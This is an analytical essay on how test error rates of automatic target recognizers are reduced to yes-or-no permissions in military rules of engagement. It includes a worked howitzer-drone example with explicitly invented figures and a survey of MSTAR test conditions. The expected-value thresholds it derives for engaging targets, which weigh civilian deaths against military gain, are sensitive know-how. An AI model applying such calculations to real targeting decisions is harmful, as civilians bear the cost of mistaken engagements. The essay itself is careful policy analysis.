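# From target-recognition error rates to yes-or-no permissions in rules of engagement

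## What test reports on target recognizers say and what orders say

A target recognizer is software that finds military objects in sensor data (radar, infrared, video or sonar) and assigns each one to a class, such as "tank" or "truck". This is called automatic target recognition. Some recognizers only point out objects to a human operator, while others can be part of a weapon that selects its own targets. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

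Engineers' test reports on target recognizers contain many error rates. Commanders and governments issue rules of engagement (ROE), directives on when, where, against whom and how their forces may use force. Both documents affect how a force uses a recognizer, but the rules either permit or refuse use of the weapon and leave out most of the error rates.

### How engineers test a recognizer

A test needs objects whose identity the testers already know. They place tanks and trucks in front of a sensor and log the positions, sometimes with a GPS transponder on each vehicle. Analysts then label the images. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter that defines the field's terms, calls these labels expert opinion rather than truth, because dust can hide part of a vehicle, exhaust heats the ground next to it, and vehicles that stray into the picture from a nearby base may be mislabeled.

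Some labels are policy decisions. If a military truck is a target, the testers must decide whether detecting the civilian version of the same truck counts as a correct detection or a false alarm. They can also put awkward objects into a "don't care" class, which doesn't affect the score. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of danger to civilians needs to know which choice the testers made.

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the recognizer reports. Alone it means little, since a recognizer that reports a target at every pixel detects all of them. Testers therefore also count false alarms, the reports that match no target, per image, per hour or per square kilometre. On video, one rock can set off thirty false alarms a second, and somebody has to decide whether to count that as one error or thirty. Commanders would most like to see very low false-alarm rates, but these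 are the hardest to establish in a field test. To verify a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre, testers would have to label an area nearly the size of Connecticut, by the chapter's estimate.

For the classes themselves, testers use a confusion matrix. Each row is a true class, each column is a class the recognizer declared, and each entry counts the objects that fell there. With tanks as targets and civilian trucks as non-targets, the smallest useful version looks like this:

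| True class | Declared "tank" | Declared "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | correct | missed target |
| Civilian truck | misidentified as a target | correct |

The misidentification rate is the share of objects of one true class that the recognizer declares to be another. For civilian safety, the important rate is in the bottom row, the number of trucks declared tanks divided by the total number of trucks. (The share of "tank" declarations that are correct is a different number, and it depends on how many tanks there are.) A matrix can show how often non-targets are declared targets only if non-targets have a row. The chapter's three-class example, with tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers, has no such row because the testers showed the recognizer only targets. Even high accuracy in such a matrix does not show how often the recognizer would mistake a bus for a target.

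Accuracy also depends on what engineers call operating conditions. These include the state of the target (a turned turret, battle damage), the sensor and its viewing angle, the range, the weather, the background, and interactions such as a vehicle tucked into a tree line. Testers sort their images into cells (a "bin" in the chapter), each a combination of target class and operating conditions with its own error rate and number of trials. Five classes at four ranges, with two sensors and three levels of clutter, make 120 cells. Some conditions are hard to define. Nobody has found a fully satisfactory measure of clutter, for example, because a scene that confuses one recognizer may be easy for another.

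Adding all the cells of the matrix together gives a single pooled rate. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that the overall fraction correct assumes the mix of objects in the test matches the mix in the field, and that the only way to avoid this assumption is to leave the matrix unaggregated. Errors also cluster. Testers sometimes plant "confusers", non-targets that resemble targets, and they call the few that cause far more than their share of the errors "bad actors".

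The table may omit some of the worst conditions. A test can exclude a recognizer's failures to detect targets that are out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. The table then shows no poor score for those conditions, and a reader can easily overlook the omission.

### What a confidence interval covers, and what a score is

Testers pay for flight hours and drivers, and may have to rent the test site and the foreign vehicles, so many cells contain few trials. A confidence interval shows the resulting uncertainty as a range of error rates compatible with the results. A 95 percent interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the same test. Two errors in 40 independent trials and 20 errors in 400 both give a rate of 5 percent, but the 95 percent interval is about 1 to 17 percent for the first result and about 3 to 8 percent for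 the second.

That range accounts only for chance in the draw of trials. It does not widen because the test took place in a desert and the war is in a city. *Definitions and Performance Measures* says that the rigorous statistical model needed to justify such bounds is generally lacking, and that the bounds would in any case apply to a closed experiment, "not the infinitely varying real world". The chapter lists enemy decoys, dead bugs on the window in front of an infrared sensor, and changed tactics among the things that make test results an unreliable guide to performance in the field.

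The word "confidence" has a second use, and confusing the two causes a good deal of trouble. A recognizer may declare an object a tank "with 0.8 confidence". The 0.8 is a score that the software computes for one object at the moment of detection. Testers calculate an error rate by counting errors over many objects whose identity they know. Only a test can show whether declarations with a score of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time, and the answer can change from cell to cell.

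A recognizer's scores may be unreliable for two reasons. First, they often depend on the assumptions that all classes are equally common and that the training images resemble the present scene. A recognizer trained on night images will still produce scores at noon, and those scores won't necessarily be lower. Second, the scores for the known classes must add up to one. Without an "other" class, the recognizer has to divide the entire score for a school bus among known classes such as tank, truck and personnel carrier.

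Test plans normally include pass/fail criteria too, so the buyer's acceptance test can be the first step that reduces many numbers to a yes or no, long before any commander sees the system.

### What rules of engagement look like

The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) for military lawyers, following US joint doctrine, defines ROE as directives from competent military authority that set out the circumstances and limitations under which US forces start or continue combat. It also notes that the standing US rules are classified SECRET. Most countries guard theirs similarly, so outsiders know the form of ROE largely from unclassified handbooks for training and exercises.

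Four military lawyers and officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which lists numbered rules from which any country can assemble its own set. National authorities, or the governing body of an organisation such as the UN, approve the rules of engagement (ROE). Lower-level commanders may tighten them but never loosen them. ROE are binding orders in some countries and guidance in others. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, published in the journal *International Law Studies*, is also meant to help users develop national and multinational ROE for training, exercises, war games and operations, according to its abstract.

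Almost every Sanremo rule ends in "is permitted" or "is prohibited". Of the two rules on air-to-air engagement beyond visual range, one prohibits it and the other permits it against hostile aircraft. Many rules contain a blank, marked SPECIFY, for an area, a nationality, a type of weapon, a distance or a kind of conduct. The rule for attacking enemy forces in war, for instance, has blanks for the area and for who counts as the enemy. If the rules issued to a commander don't cover an action, the commander has no authority for it beyond self-defence. A higher headquarters can "retain" a rule, so that subordinates must request permission to use it, either each time or for a stated period.

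The rules most relevant to recognizers are those on identifying targets. One requires identification by eye, with or without binoculars. Another lets the drafter require a certain number or combination of means from a list of thirteen, including thermal imaging, electronic intercepts, acoustic analysis, flight path and "identification friend or foe", a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Other rules permit or prohibit identification data from a named source, so an order could allow or forbid the use of a particular recognizer. None of the rules addresses how often any of the means is wrong, or under what conditions.

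Error rates could still appear in the justification a commander sends when requesting a new rule. The higher headquarters replies with a list of rules granted and refused, adding a line of amplification where it wants one. In the handbook's sample exchange, a naval commander asks for two rules and is granted one and denied the other.

Cole and colleagues also provide an eleven-step model checklist for planned attacks. Most of the steps are yes-or-no questions, and several answers lead straight to "DO NOT ATTACK". The questions cover authority, protected sites, military advantage, precautions, warnings and expected harm to civilians. None is about how sure anyone is that the target is what it appears to be.

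### Free, tight, hold

Air defence has the most compressed orders because crews may have only seconds to decide. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the joint manual on countering air and missile threats, defines three weapons control statuses. Under "weapons free", a unit may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority. The area air defense commander sets the status and can delegate that power. Different statuses can apply at the same time to different weapons or blocks of airspace, or to aircraft and ballistic missiles. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) still lists weapons control status among the commander's three tools for managing an air battle, along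 with air defence warnings and direct orders to fire or stop firing.

A change of status also changes which of a recognizer's errors can kill the wrong people. Under "tight", the dangerous error is declaring a friendly or civilian aircraft hostile. Under "free", failing to declare a friendly aircraft friendly is enough. These errors are separate entries in the confusion matrix, and their rates may differ widely. The order to switch a battery from one status to the other is a single word, which US forces generally pass by voice or chat.

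### How far "yes or no" is accurate

ROE can depend on judgment and matters of degree. A 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article discussed an incident near Libya in which the lead F-14 pilot took more care than the rules demanded, partly because he had the range to do so. The article concluded that ROE seldom if ever draw an absolute line and that judgment always remains. The Sanremo handbook's summary table for a multinational fleet consists of YES and NO entries, but several of the YES entries carry a footnote. One nation's ships may board a resisting vessel "only if low threat of resistance", which is a matter of degree. Some rules also indirectly restrict a sensor's operating conditions. For example, a crew that must identify its target by eye cannot do so through cloud or from very far away.

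Identification standards also leave room for judgment. US forces work under a requirement called positive identification (PID), meaning reasonable certainty that an object is a lawful target. The requirement does not define reasonable certainty as a percentage. PID applies to what Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* calls the direct targeting decision, which is whether the object of attack is a legitimate military target and not a civilian. How much civilian harm an attack may cause is a separate decision. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-01 Counterair Operations* similarly calls for combat identification to characterize an object accurately enough "to support an engagement decision" but does not specify how accurate that is.

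The Air Force publication separates three levels of identification: friend, foe or neutral; type of platform; and intent. A recognizer trained on vehicle types works mainly on the second. It can correctly identify a vehicle as a T-72, but that T-72 may belong to a NATO army. Even if the recognizer's confusion matrix were perfect, PID would still require other sources to establish whether the vehicle is friend, foe or neutral.

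Publicly known orders restrict place, time, type of target, type of weapon and the conduct of the other side, and they move decisions up to higher commanders. They rarely contain an error rate, or a condition chosen because the error rate gets worse there. An officer who fills in the Sanremo rule on means of identification can write "thermal imaging". The form has room for "under three kilometres, in low clutter", but it does not prompt her to add that, or to note that the test result for partly hidden trucks rests on eleven trials. The people who fire may have even less information, since junior officers seldom see the full ROE, according to the textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement*.

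Perhaps orders do not need to include the table of test results. If a recognizer does well in every condition in the table that a force will meet, or if the weapon operates over open sea where the only objects are warships, the permission may be the same whichever part of the table one reads. But the ICRC reports that limits on where forces may use autonomous weapons, and against what, are loosening. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on the law of armed conflict, argues that a reasonable targeting decision depends on a fair evaluation of the evidence, including the quality of the data and methods behind it. What does a commander lose by receiving the permission without the table, and when would the table have changed the decision?

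## A worked example: turning a table of error rates into one permission

An example with invented figures can put a number on that loss, and the arithmetic would be the same for a real weapon. A recognizer on an armed drone looks for howitzers. Before purchase, testers show it civilian heavy vehicles, such as mobile cranes and drilling rigs, 840 times and count how often it declares one a howitzer. They test on open ground and in a village, at short and long range in each.

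| Cell | Errors / trials | Misidentification rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, short range | 2 / 400 | 0.5% | 0.1 to 1.8% |
| Open ground, long range | 6 / 300 | 2% | 0.7 to 4.3% |
| Village, short range | 3 / 100 | 3% | 0.6 to 8.5% |
| Village, long range | 4 / 40 | 10% | 2.8 to 23.7% |
| All cells pooled | 15 / 840 | 1.8% | 1.0 to 2.9% |

The buyer requires a misidentification rate below 3 percent. The pooled rate is 1.8 percent, and the upper end of its interval is also below 3 percent, so the recognizer passes and the next order permits its use against howitzers. However, at long range in villages, it misidentified one in ten civilian vehicles as howitzers.

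### Pooled rates and small cells

The table uses "exact" (Clopper-Pearson) intervals, one of several kinds that Lu (2020) describes in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For the village at long range, 40 trials would produce four or more errors 2.5 percent of the time if the true error rate were at the lower end of the interval, and four or fewer 2.5 percent of the time if it were at the upper end.

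The usual textbook shortcut is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / trials). For 4 errors in 40 trials, it gives 0.7 to 19.3 percent, and the upper limit, which matters for civilians, is too low. For a cell without errors, it gives an interval of zero width. *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics* (Ross, 2001) found that with the small samples common in recognizer tests, the real chance that a conventional interval misses the true rate can be off from the stated chance by up to 50 percent.

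Many published results have no confidence interval. Kerekes (2008), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Confidence Intervals and Regions*, observed that researchers nearly always present detection and false-alarm figures as precise values, although the figures are estimates. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, offers a simple remedy, which is to write each entry of the confusion matrix as a ratio so that readers can see how much data is behind it. A commander who reads "4/40" instead of "10%" also learns that the rate is based on 40 cases.

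Pass/fail tests also lose information. In Lu's example, a buyer wants a detector that finds at least 95 percent of sources and runs 20 trials. The buyer rejects the detector only if it finds 16 or fewer, a result that would be very unlikely if it met the standard. A detector that finds only 80 percent of sources would pass this test 41 percent of the time.

The pooled rate also depends heavily on how the testers divided their trials. Nearly half of the 840 were on open ground at short range, probably because such trials are cheap and easy to set up. With the same four cell rates but equal numbers of trials in each cell, the pooled rate would be 3.9 percent and the recognizer would fail. Adding 1,000 trials on open ground at short range to the original 840, at the same 0.5 percent error rate, would lower the pooled rate to 1.1 percent without any change to the software. Each pooled rate holds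 only for a force that meets the same mix of conditions, and the order doesn't include that mix.

Pooling has some merit, though, because a small cell can look bad by chance. If the true error rate in the village at long range were 1.8 percent, the probability of four or more errors in 40 trials would be about 0.6 percent. Chance would therefore be a poor explanation if somebody had singled out that cell beforehand. But in a report with 240 cells of 40 trials each, all with a true rate of 1.8 percent, one or two would probably look this bad by chance. When somebody finds a bad cell by scanning a long table for its worst entry, it is sometimes better to run more trials there before rewriting the order.

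### The probability that a declared howitzer is a howitzer

The drone's operator sees a declaration and wants to know whether it is right. The misidentification rate doesn't answer that question alone, because the answer also depends on how many civilian vehicles there are for each howitzer. Suppose that there are 20, in every cell, and that the recognizer detects 85 percent of howitzers under all conditions. (In a real test the detection rate would vary by cell too.)

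Take 100 howitzers and 2,000 civilian vehicles in each cell. The recognizer correctly declares 85 of the howitzers. On open ground at short range it also declares 0.5 percent of the civilian vehicles, which is 10 of them, so 85 of its 95 declarations are right. That share, 89 percent, is the posterior probability. As a formula, with *d* for the detection rate, *q* for the misidentification rate and *k* for the number of civilian vehicles per howitzer:

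posterior probability = *d* / (*d* + *k* × *q*)

| Cell | Right declarations | Wrong declarations | Posterior probability | Range from the 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, short range | 85 | 10 | 89% | 70 to 99% |
| Open ground, long range | 85 | 40 | 68% | 50 to 85% |
| Village, short range | 85 | 60 | 59% | 33 to 87% |
| Village, long range | 85 | 200 | 30% | 15 to 60% |

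A recognizer that just misses the seemingly strict requirement of "less than 3 percent", at exactly 3 percent, is wrong in about four of every ten declarations. The same effect occurs in mass screening. According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), the turning point comes when the expected number of false alarms becomes comparable to the number of true ones, and reliability collapses once false alarms far outnumber true ones. In the village at long range, false alarms outnumber true ones by more than two to one. The ranges in the last column reflect only chance variation in the misidentification trials. Errors in the detection rate or in the count of civilian vehicles would widen them further.

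Weapons engineers use the same formula. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) is about flying munitions that search an area and attack whatever the sensor reports as a target. Its expression for the chance of hitting a real target contains the same ratio, but uses the densities of real and false targets on the ground instead of a vehicle count. Kish, Jacques and Pachter expect intelligence on the enemy's forces to supply both densities.

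The base rate can change faster than the software does. With 5 civilian vehicles per howitzer instead of 20, a declaration in the village at short range is right 85 percent of the time instead of 59. On a market day with 60 per howitzer, the share of correct declarations in even the best cell drops from 89 to 74 percent. No test report can supply these ratios, because they depend on where the force will fight.

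### How probable is probable enough?

Let *p* be the posterior probability, *B* the benefit of engaging a real howitzer and *C* the cost of engaging a civilian vehicle by mistake. Count holding fire as zero. Firing then has an average value of *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If a wrong engagement is four times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 4/5, or 80 percent. Only open ground at short range, at 89 percent, is above it. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives an equivalent formula outside the military, for software that decides whether a donated kidney should leave the normal order of allocation.

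In the village at long range, the recognizer's worst cell, the posterior probability could be anywhere from 15 to 60 percent. At a cost ratio of 4 to 1 the threshold is 80 percent, so more trials there almost certainly wouldn't change the decision and would probably waste money. On open ground at short range, its best cell, the probability could be anywhere from 70 to 99 percent. That interval includes the threshold, so more trials could change the decision. At a cost ratio of 1 to 1 the threshold is 50 percent, and more trials in the village at long range become worthwhile.

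No experiment can measure the 4. It depends on how someone weighs the death of a crane driver against the removal of a gun that may be shelling a town or the commander's own troops, and people disagree about that for reasons that have little to do with statistics. Somebody who believes no military gain can make up for killing a civilian by mistake sets the threshold at 100 percent, which no recognizer meets. A battalion under fire from the howitzers may put *B* very high, while the people who bear *C* have no part in choosing it.

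*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which models how people and automated systems share decisions such as engaging a target, says that somebody has to assess this cost. Its example is a very high cost for classifying a civilian as a target. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) simulates an autonomous weapon and assigns weights to "force protection" and "proportionality". The more weight force protection has, the more likely the weapon is to engage. The simulated rules of engagement include one pair of accuracy figures for detecting non-combatants, 95 percent precision and 92 percent recall, but don't break them down by condition.

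Instead of naming a cost ratio, a planner can set a ceiling on mistakes. In Kish and colleagues' method, "the designer or mission planner" chooses the highest acceptable probability of attacking a false target, and the software maximizes hits within that limit. In one of their examples, a munition looks for a single target in an area with about 25 false ones. Without a ceiling, the best setting gives a 54 percent chance of attacking the target and a 32 percent chance of attacking something else. With a ceiling of 20 percent, the chance of attacking the target falls to 48 percent. A planner who accepts this exchange gives up about 5 chances in 100 of a hit to avoid 12 in 100 of a mistake, and so is still judging how bad a mistake is relative to a missed hit.

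The most complete military version of this calculation is in Ralston (1999), *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. Ralston combines four imperfect sources of information about an aircraft (a radio query, a visual sighting, automatic recognition and reports over a data network) into 54 possible sets of readings. For each set he calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable those readings are from a hostile aircraft than from a friendly one. Declaring "hostile" only when this ratio is above a certain cut-off minimizes the overall harm from errors. The cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on the proportion of friendly aircraft in the sky, but not on the sensors. Engineers can therefore measure the sensors while commanders debate how harmful each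 error is.

If 90 percent of the aircraft are friendly, the cut-off is 81, using error penalties that Ralston picked for illustration. The set of readings that points most strongly to a hostile aircraft has a ratio of 270, so some aircraft qualify, though the system declares only 13 percent of hostile aircraft hostile. If 99 percent are friendly, as Ralston says could happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the cut-off rises to about 890. No set of readings reaches it, so the best rule is never to engage on this evidence, even though the sensors are as good as before.

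The howitzer case works the same way. The cut-off is 80, which is the 20 civilian vehicles per howitzer times the cost ratio of 4. On open ground, the likelihood ratio is 170 (0.85 / 0.005) at short range, which passes, and 42.5 at long range, which fails. Dividing a likelihood ratio by the cost ratio gives the number of civilian vehicles per howitzer above which firing is no longer worthwhile and the permission expires. That limit is about 42 for open ground at short range and about two for the village at long range.

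### Three orders compared

Suppose that in each of the four cells the drones meet 100 howitzers and 2,000 civilian vehicles, and they engage everything the recognizer labels a howitzer, with no human check to remove errors. Each correct engagement scores +1 and each wrong one scores −4.

If the order permits use everywhere, the force engages 340 howitzers and 310 civilian vehicles, for a total of 340 − 1,240 = −900. If the order refuses use, the total is zero and all 400 howitzers stay in action. If the order permits use only on open ground at short range, the force engages 85 howitzers and 10 civilian vehicles, for a total of 85 − 40 = +45. This last order is a conditional authorization, a permission that holds only while stated operating conditions are met.

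An unconditional yes and an unconditional no are both mistakes here, and a careful commander could easily make either one. A commander who reads only that the recognizer met its 3 percent requirement says yes. One who also calculates the posterior probability from the pooled rate gets 70 percent, which is below 80, and says no. The no is much safer, but it rules out using the recognizer in the one cell where it was good enough.

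The result depends on the cost ratio:

| Cost of a wrong engagement (right one = 1) | Threshold | "Yes" everywhere | "No" | Best conditional order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | +262.5 | 0 | +262.5 (all four cells) |
| 1 | 50% | +30 | 0 | +145 (all but village at long range) |
| 2 | 67% | −280 | 0 | +70 (open ground, both ranges) |
| 4 | 80% | −900 | 0 | +45 (open ground, short range) |
| 10 | 91% | −2,760 | 0 | 0 (nowhere) |

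At the top and bottom of the table, a single yes or no works as well as a detailed order. Someone who thinks a wrong engagement matters less than about 0.4 times as much as a right one should permit use everywhere, and someone who thinks it matters more than 8.5 times as much should refuse it everywhere. A detailed order helps only between those two figures. People who care most about civilian harm may therefore have no use for one with this recognizer, since their answer is no in every cell.

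Since the ratio is so contested, it seems better to show commanders the whole table than to choose one row for them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* does something similar for kidneys, reporting results for seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9.

### Thirty clean trials in the snow

Suppose the testers also ran 30 trials in snow, and the recognizer made no errors. The table's entry for snow would be 0 percent, the lowest error rate in the report.

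The rule of three, a rule of thumb from medicine, shows how little 30 snow trials without an error prove. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no errors, which is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, where *q* is the true error rate. That chance falls to 5 percent when *n* × *q* is about 3. For 30 trials the limit is 10 percent, the same as the error rate for the village at long range. If the true rate in snow were 5 percent, about one 30-trial test in five would still show no errors.

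So with 20 civilian vehicles per howitzer, a declaration in snow may be right anywhere from 30 to 100 percent of the time. To clear the 80 percent threshold, the misidentification rate must be about 1 percent or less. Testers would need about 280 trials in snow without an error to show this with 95 percent confidence.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues against putting the upper limit into every calculation, using a case from Smith's own family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate was zero, she certainly had the disorder. At the rule-of-three limit, the probability was 1.8 percent. Averaging over all the plausible rates gave 5.3 percent, which is the right figure for a decision about one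 baby. The "conservative" error rate made the disorder look less likely than it was, so it was not the cautious choice for a parent. In a weapon, the upper limit does favour holding fire, which protects the crane driver but also spares howitzers that the drone could have engaged.

The same averaging helps with the open ground at short range, where the interval included the threshold. If all misidentification rates were equally plausible before the test, the average rate after 2 errors in 400 trials is about 0.75 percent, and the posterior probability is 85 percent instead of 89, still above 80 percent. This starting assumption is debatable. Winkler and colleagues show that when a test produces no errors, different "neutral" starting assumptions lead to very different answers.

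### Cells that nobody tested

The example in the previous section had 120 cells. Adding snow or no snow makes 240. At 100 trials per cell, that requires 24,000 trials, each with a real vehicle in a known place. Even if the recognizer made no errors, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of about 3 percent on the error rate in each cell, which is too high for an 80 percent threshold with 20 civilian vehicles per howitzer. At 280 trials per cell, the total is about 67,000.

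So testers leave cells out. *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (Higdon, 2001), a thesis at the US Air Force's graduate school, describes the common practice at the time. Testers began with a baseline, such as a tank on grass with its turret forward, changed one thing, collected images, and changed it back before changing anything else. Combinations of conditions were "seldom, if ever, tested". In the howitzer case, testers following this practice would try long range on open ground and short range in the village, but never long range in the village.

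Higdon proposes choosing the combinations more carefully. Seven conditions with two settings each make 128 combinations, but testers can use a well-chosen 16 to estimate the effect of each condition and, by his account, of pairs of conditions. With only 16, they can't tell some effects apart, so they have to assume that complicated interactions among many conditions are small. He also recommends logistic regression, a statistical method that works with odds instead of percentages.

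The invented data show why the choice of method matters. Moving from short to long range on open ground adds 1.5 percentage points to the error rate, and moving from open ground to the village adds 2.5. Adding both to the baseline predicts 4.5 percent for the village at long range. Long range multiplies the baseline odds of an error by about 4, and the village multiplies them by about 6. Applying both factors predicts 11 percent, close to the 10 percent that the testers found. An analyst using odds could therefore have predicted the high error rate without a single trial in that cell. The prediction would have rested on only 11 errors in the other three cells, and it could have been badly wrong if range and buildings interacted in some unexpected way, but it would still have been much better than a blank cell that a reader takes for zero.

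No method helps with a condition nobody thought of. Dudgeon warns that testing a recognizer on a large set of images may give little insight into situations the images don't represent, and real recognizers lose accuracy when conditions change. A plain yes covers the untested cells along with the tested ones, while a conditional order excludes the untested cells unless somebody deliberately adds them.

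### The same error in a hundred weapons

A misidentification rate of 10 percent could mean that every civilian vehicle has a one-in-ten chance of looking like a howitzer at a given moment, or that one type of vehicle in ten, such as a drilling rig with its mast lowered, looks like a howitzer every time. The table entry would be "4/40" in both cases. If all four errors came from one drilling rig that drove past four times, the trials were not independent, and the true uncertainty is wider than the interval in the table.

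The distinction hardly matters for a single shot, but it matters a great deal for a hundred drones with the same software. Suppose each drone meets one civilian vehicle in the village at long range. If the errors are independent, about 10 of the drones misidentify their vehicle, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If the error depends entirely on the vehicle type and all the drones meet the same type, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them makes a mistake and a 10 percent chance that all hundred do. The average is 10 in both cases. A commander who could accept a small, steady number of mistakes might well refuse a 10 percent chance of a massacre on a road full of drilling rigs, and she cannot tell from the error rate alone which of the two she is permitting.

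All the drones also share the same true error rate, so buying more of them doesn't average out the uncertainty about it. With 2,000 civilian vehicles in the village at long range, the best estimate is 200 wrong declarations. If the true rate were known to be exactly 10 percent, and errors were independent, chance would vary that number only from about 174 to 226. But the interval for the rate runs from 2.8 to 23.7 percent, so the plausible range is about 56 to 473. Winkler and colleagues make the general point that an average rate is enough for one decision, but predicting the number of errors over many uses requires the full distribution of plausible rates.

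### When one word is enough

The best defence of a yes-or-no order is that firing is itself a yes-or-no act. Somebody has to turn the probabilities into a decision, and the only question is who does it and when. If the officer who writes the order already knows which cell of the table applies, what the base rate is and how bad each kind of error would be, she can do the calculation herself and send down the answer. For a raid tonight on a howitzer battery in open desert, with drones that will attack from short range and almost no civilian traffic, the crew needs nothing more than "permitted". Sending them the table as well would just encourage them to redo her calculation with less time.

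The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took this kind of view in its task force's study of combat identification. It described identification systems as tools controlled by the field commander, who sets the rules of engagement "depending on the situation". If commanders do rewrite the rules for each situation, the detail affects which order they choose and needn't appear in its text.

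The order-writer doesn't need to know the exact cell if every cell the force might meet has the same answer. At a cost ratio of 10 to 1 the recognizer fails in all four cells, and at 0.25 to 1 it passes in all four, so a single yes or no loses nothing. A single answer does lose something when an order lasts for weeks and covers both villages and open ground, with a yes in some cells and a no in others. Then only the crew or the weapon can determine which cell applies at the time of an engagement.

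Finer control isn't always worth much, either. Kish and colleagues let their munition change its sensor threshold during the flight, so that it accepted less certain targets as the area left to search shrank, and compared this with the best constant setting. In their example the gain was at most 3.4 percent, which they said might or might not justify the added complexity. But they assumed that the sensor and the density of false targets were the same over the whole search area. Where conditions vary as much as in the howitzer case, there is much more to gain.

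In theory, having the whole table can never leave a commander worse off, because she can ignore it and give the same order she would have given without it. In the example at 4 to 1, the four cells are worth +45, −75, −155 and −715. A single order has to accept all four, for a total of −900, or refuse all four, for zero. A conditional order can accept only the first, for +45. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives the general result, which I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free evidence cannot reduce a rational agent's expected utility.

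War breaks some of the conditions of Good's theorem. One is that the decision-maker's choices must not change how likely the possible states of the world are. An enemy who works out that the drones attack only on open ground at short range will move the howitzers into villages, which reduces the benefit of the conditional order and puts the people there in more danger. A plain "permitted" gives the enemy less to work out. A more detailed order also takes longer to read and is easier to misunderstand.

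Another condition is that the decision-maker can disregard the information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can have negative value for an agent who has only a range of probabilities, judges each option by its worst case, and must act on whatever signal arrives. Something similar can happen, for more ordinary reasons, to a weapon that must apply a written condition automatically. Suppose the drone has to decide for itself whether it is over open ground at short range, and it gets this wrong in one of every ten encounters that are really in the village at long range. Those mistakes lose a tenth of 715, or 71.5, which is more than the 45 the order was supposed to gain, so the conditional order is worse than a plain no. It is better than a plain no only if the drone makes this mistake in fewer than about 6 percent of such encounters, and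 the test report on howitzers and cranes contains no figure for that.

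## MSTAR and Project Maven: recognition accuracy when conditions change

In the invented howitzer example, the recognizer made 20 times as many errors at long range in a village as at short range on open ground. Published tests of real recognizers show changes of a similar size. Most of the detailed tests use radar images of parked vehicles. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that more than half of the studies in the field still use images from MSTAR, a US programme of the 1990s.

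### MSTAR and its 160 billion scenarios

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) was a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force's Wright Laboratory. It used synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed image and works at night and through cloud. A tank appears in such an image as a cluster of bright spots, where metal corners reflect the beam straight back, with dimmer patches between them.

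Small things change this pattern. According to Dudgeon, when the angle of the radar beam shifts by a few degrees, the vehicle's outline stays nearly the same, but the fine detail of light and dark changes a great deal. Fuel drums, towing cables and toolboxes also alter the image, and an enemy can add or remove them on purpose. Catlin (1997), in *System Comparison Procedures for Automatic Target Recognition Systems*, mentions a crew that had bolted a hibachi grill to the back of their tank, where its square metal corners showed up on the radar.

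Earlier recognizers compared each new image with stored real images, so they could handle only the situations those images showed. MSTAR's software used models of the vehicles to predict how each would look in a given situation. In a 1996 tutorial, Keydel, Lee and Moore present this as the method's main advantage, since engineers would not have to retrain the software for every new situation.

Testing that promise required images unlike the stored ones, so researchers distinguish two kinds of test. Under standard operating conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images. Under extended operating conditions, something important has changed. Catlin lists eight factors that MSTAR's extended conditions covered:

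| Factor | Variations |
|---|---|
| Target type | 20 |
| Aspect angle (which side of the vehicle faces the radar) | 360° |
| Depression angle (how steeply the beam points down) | 10 to 45° |
| Articulation (hatches open or closed, a missile raised or lowered) | 36 |
| Configuration (an old or new version of the T-72, for example) | 16 |
| Partial hiding behind trees, barriers and other objects | 20 |
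| Layover camouflage | 20 |
| Camouflage netting | 5 |

Catlin puts the number of combinations at over 160 billion. The laboratory's evaluators tested with about 300 images, or one for roughly every 500 million combinations. To pass, a system had to detect 90 percent of the targets, assign 90 percent of those detected to the right broad class (such as tank or truck), identify the exact type of 70 percent, and raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres.

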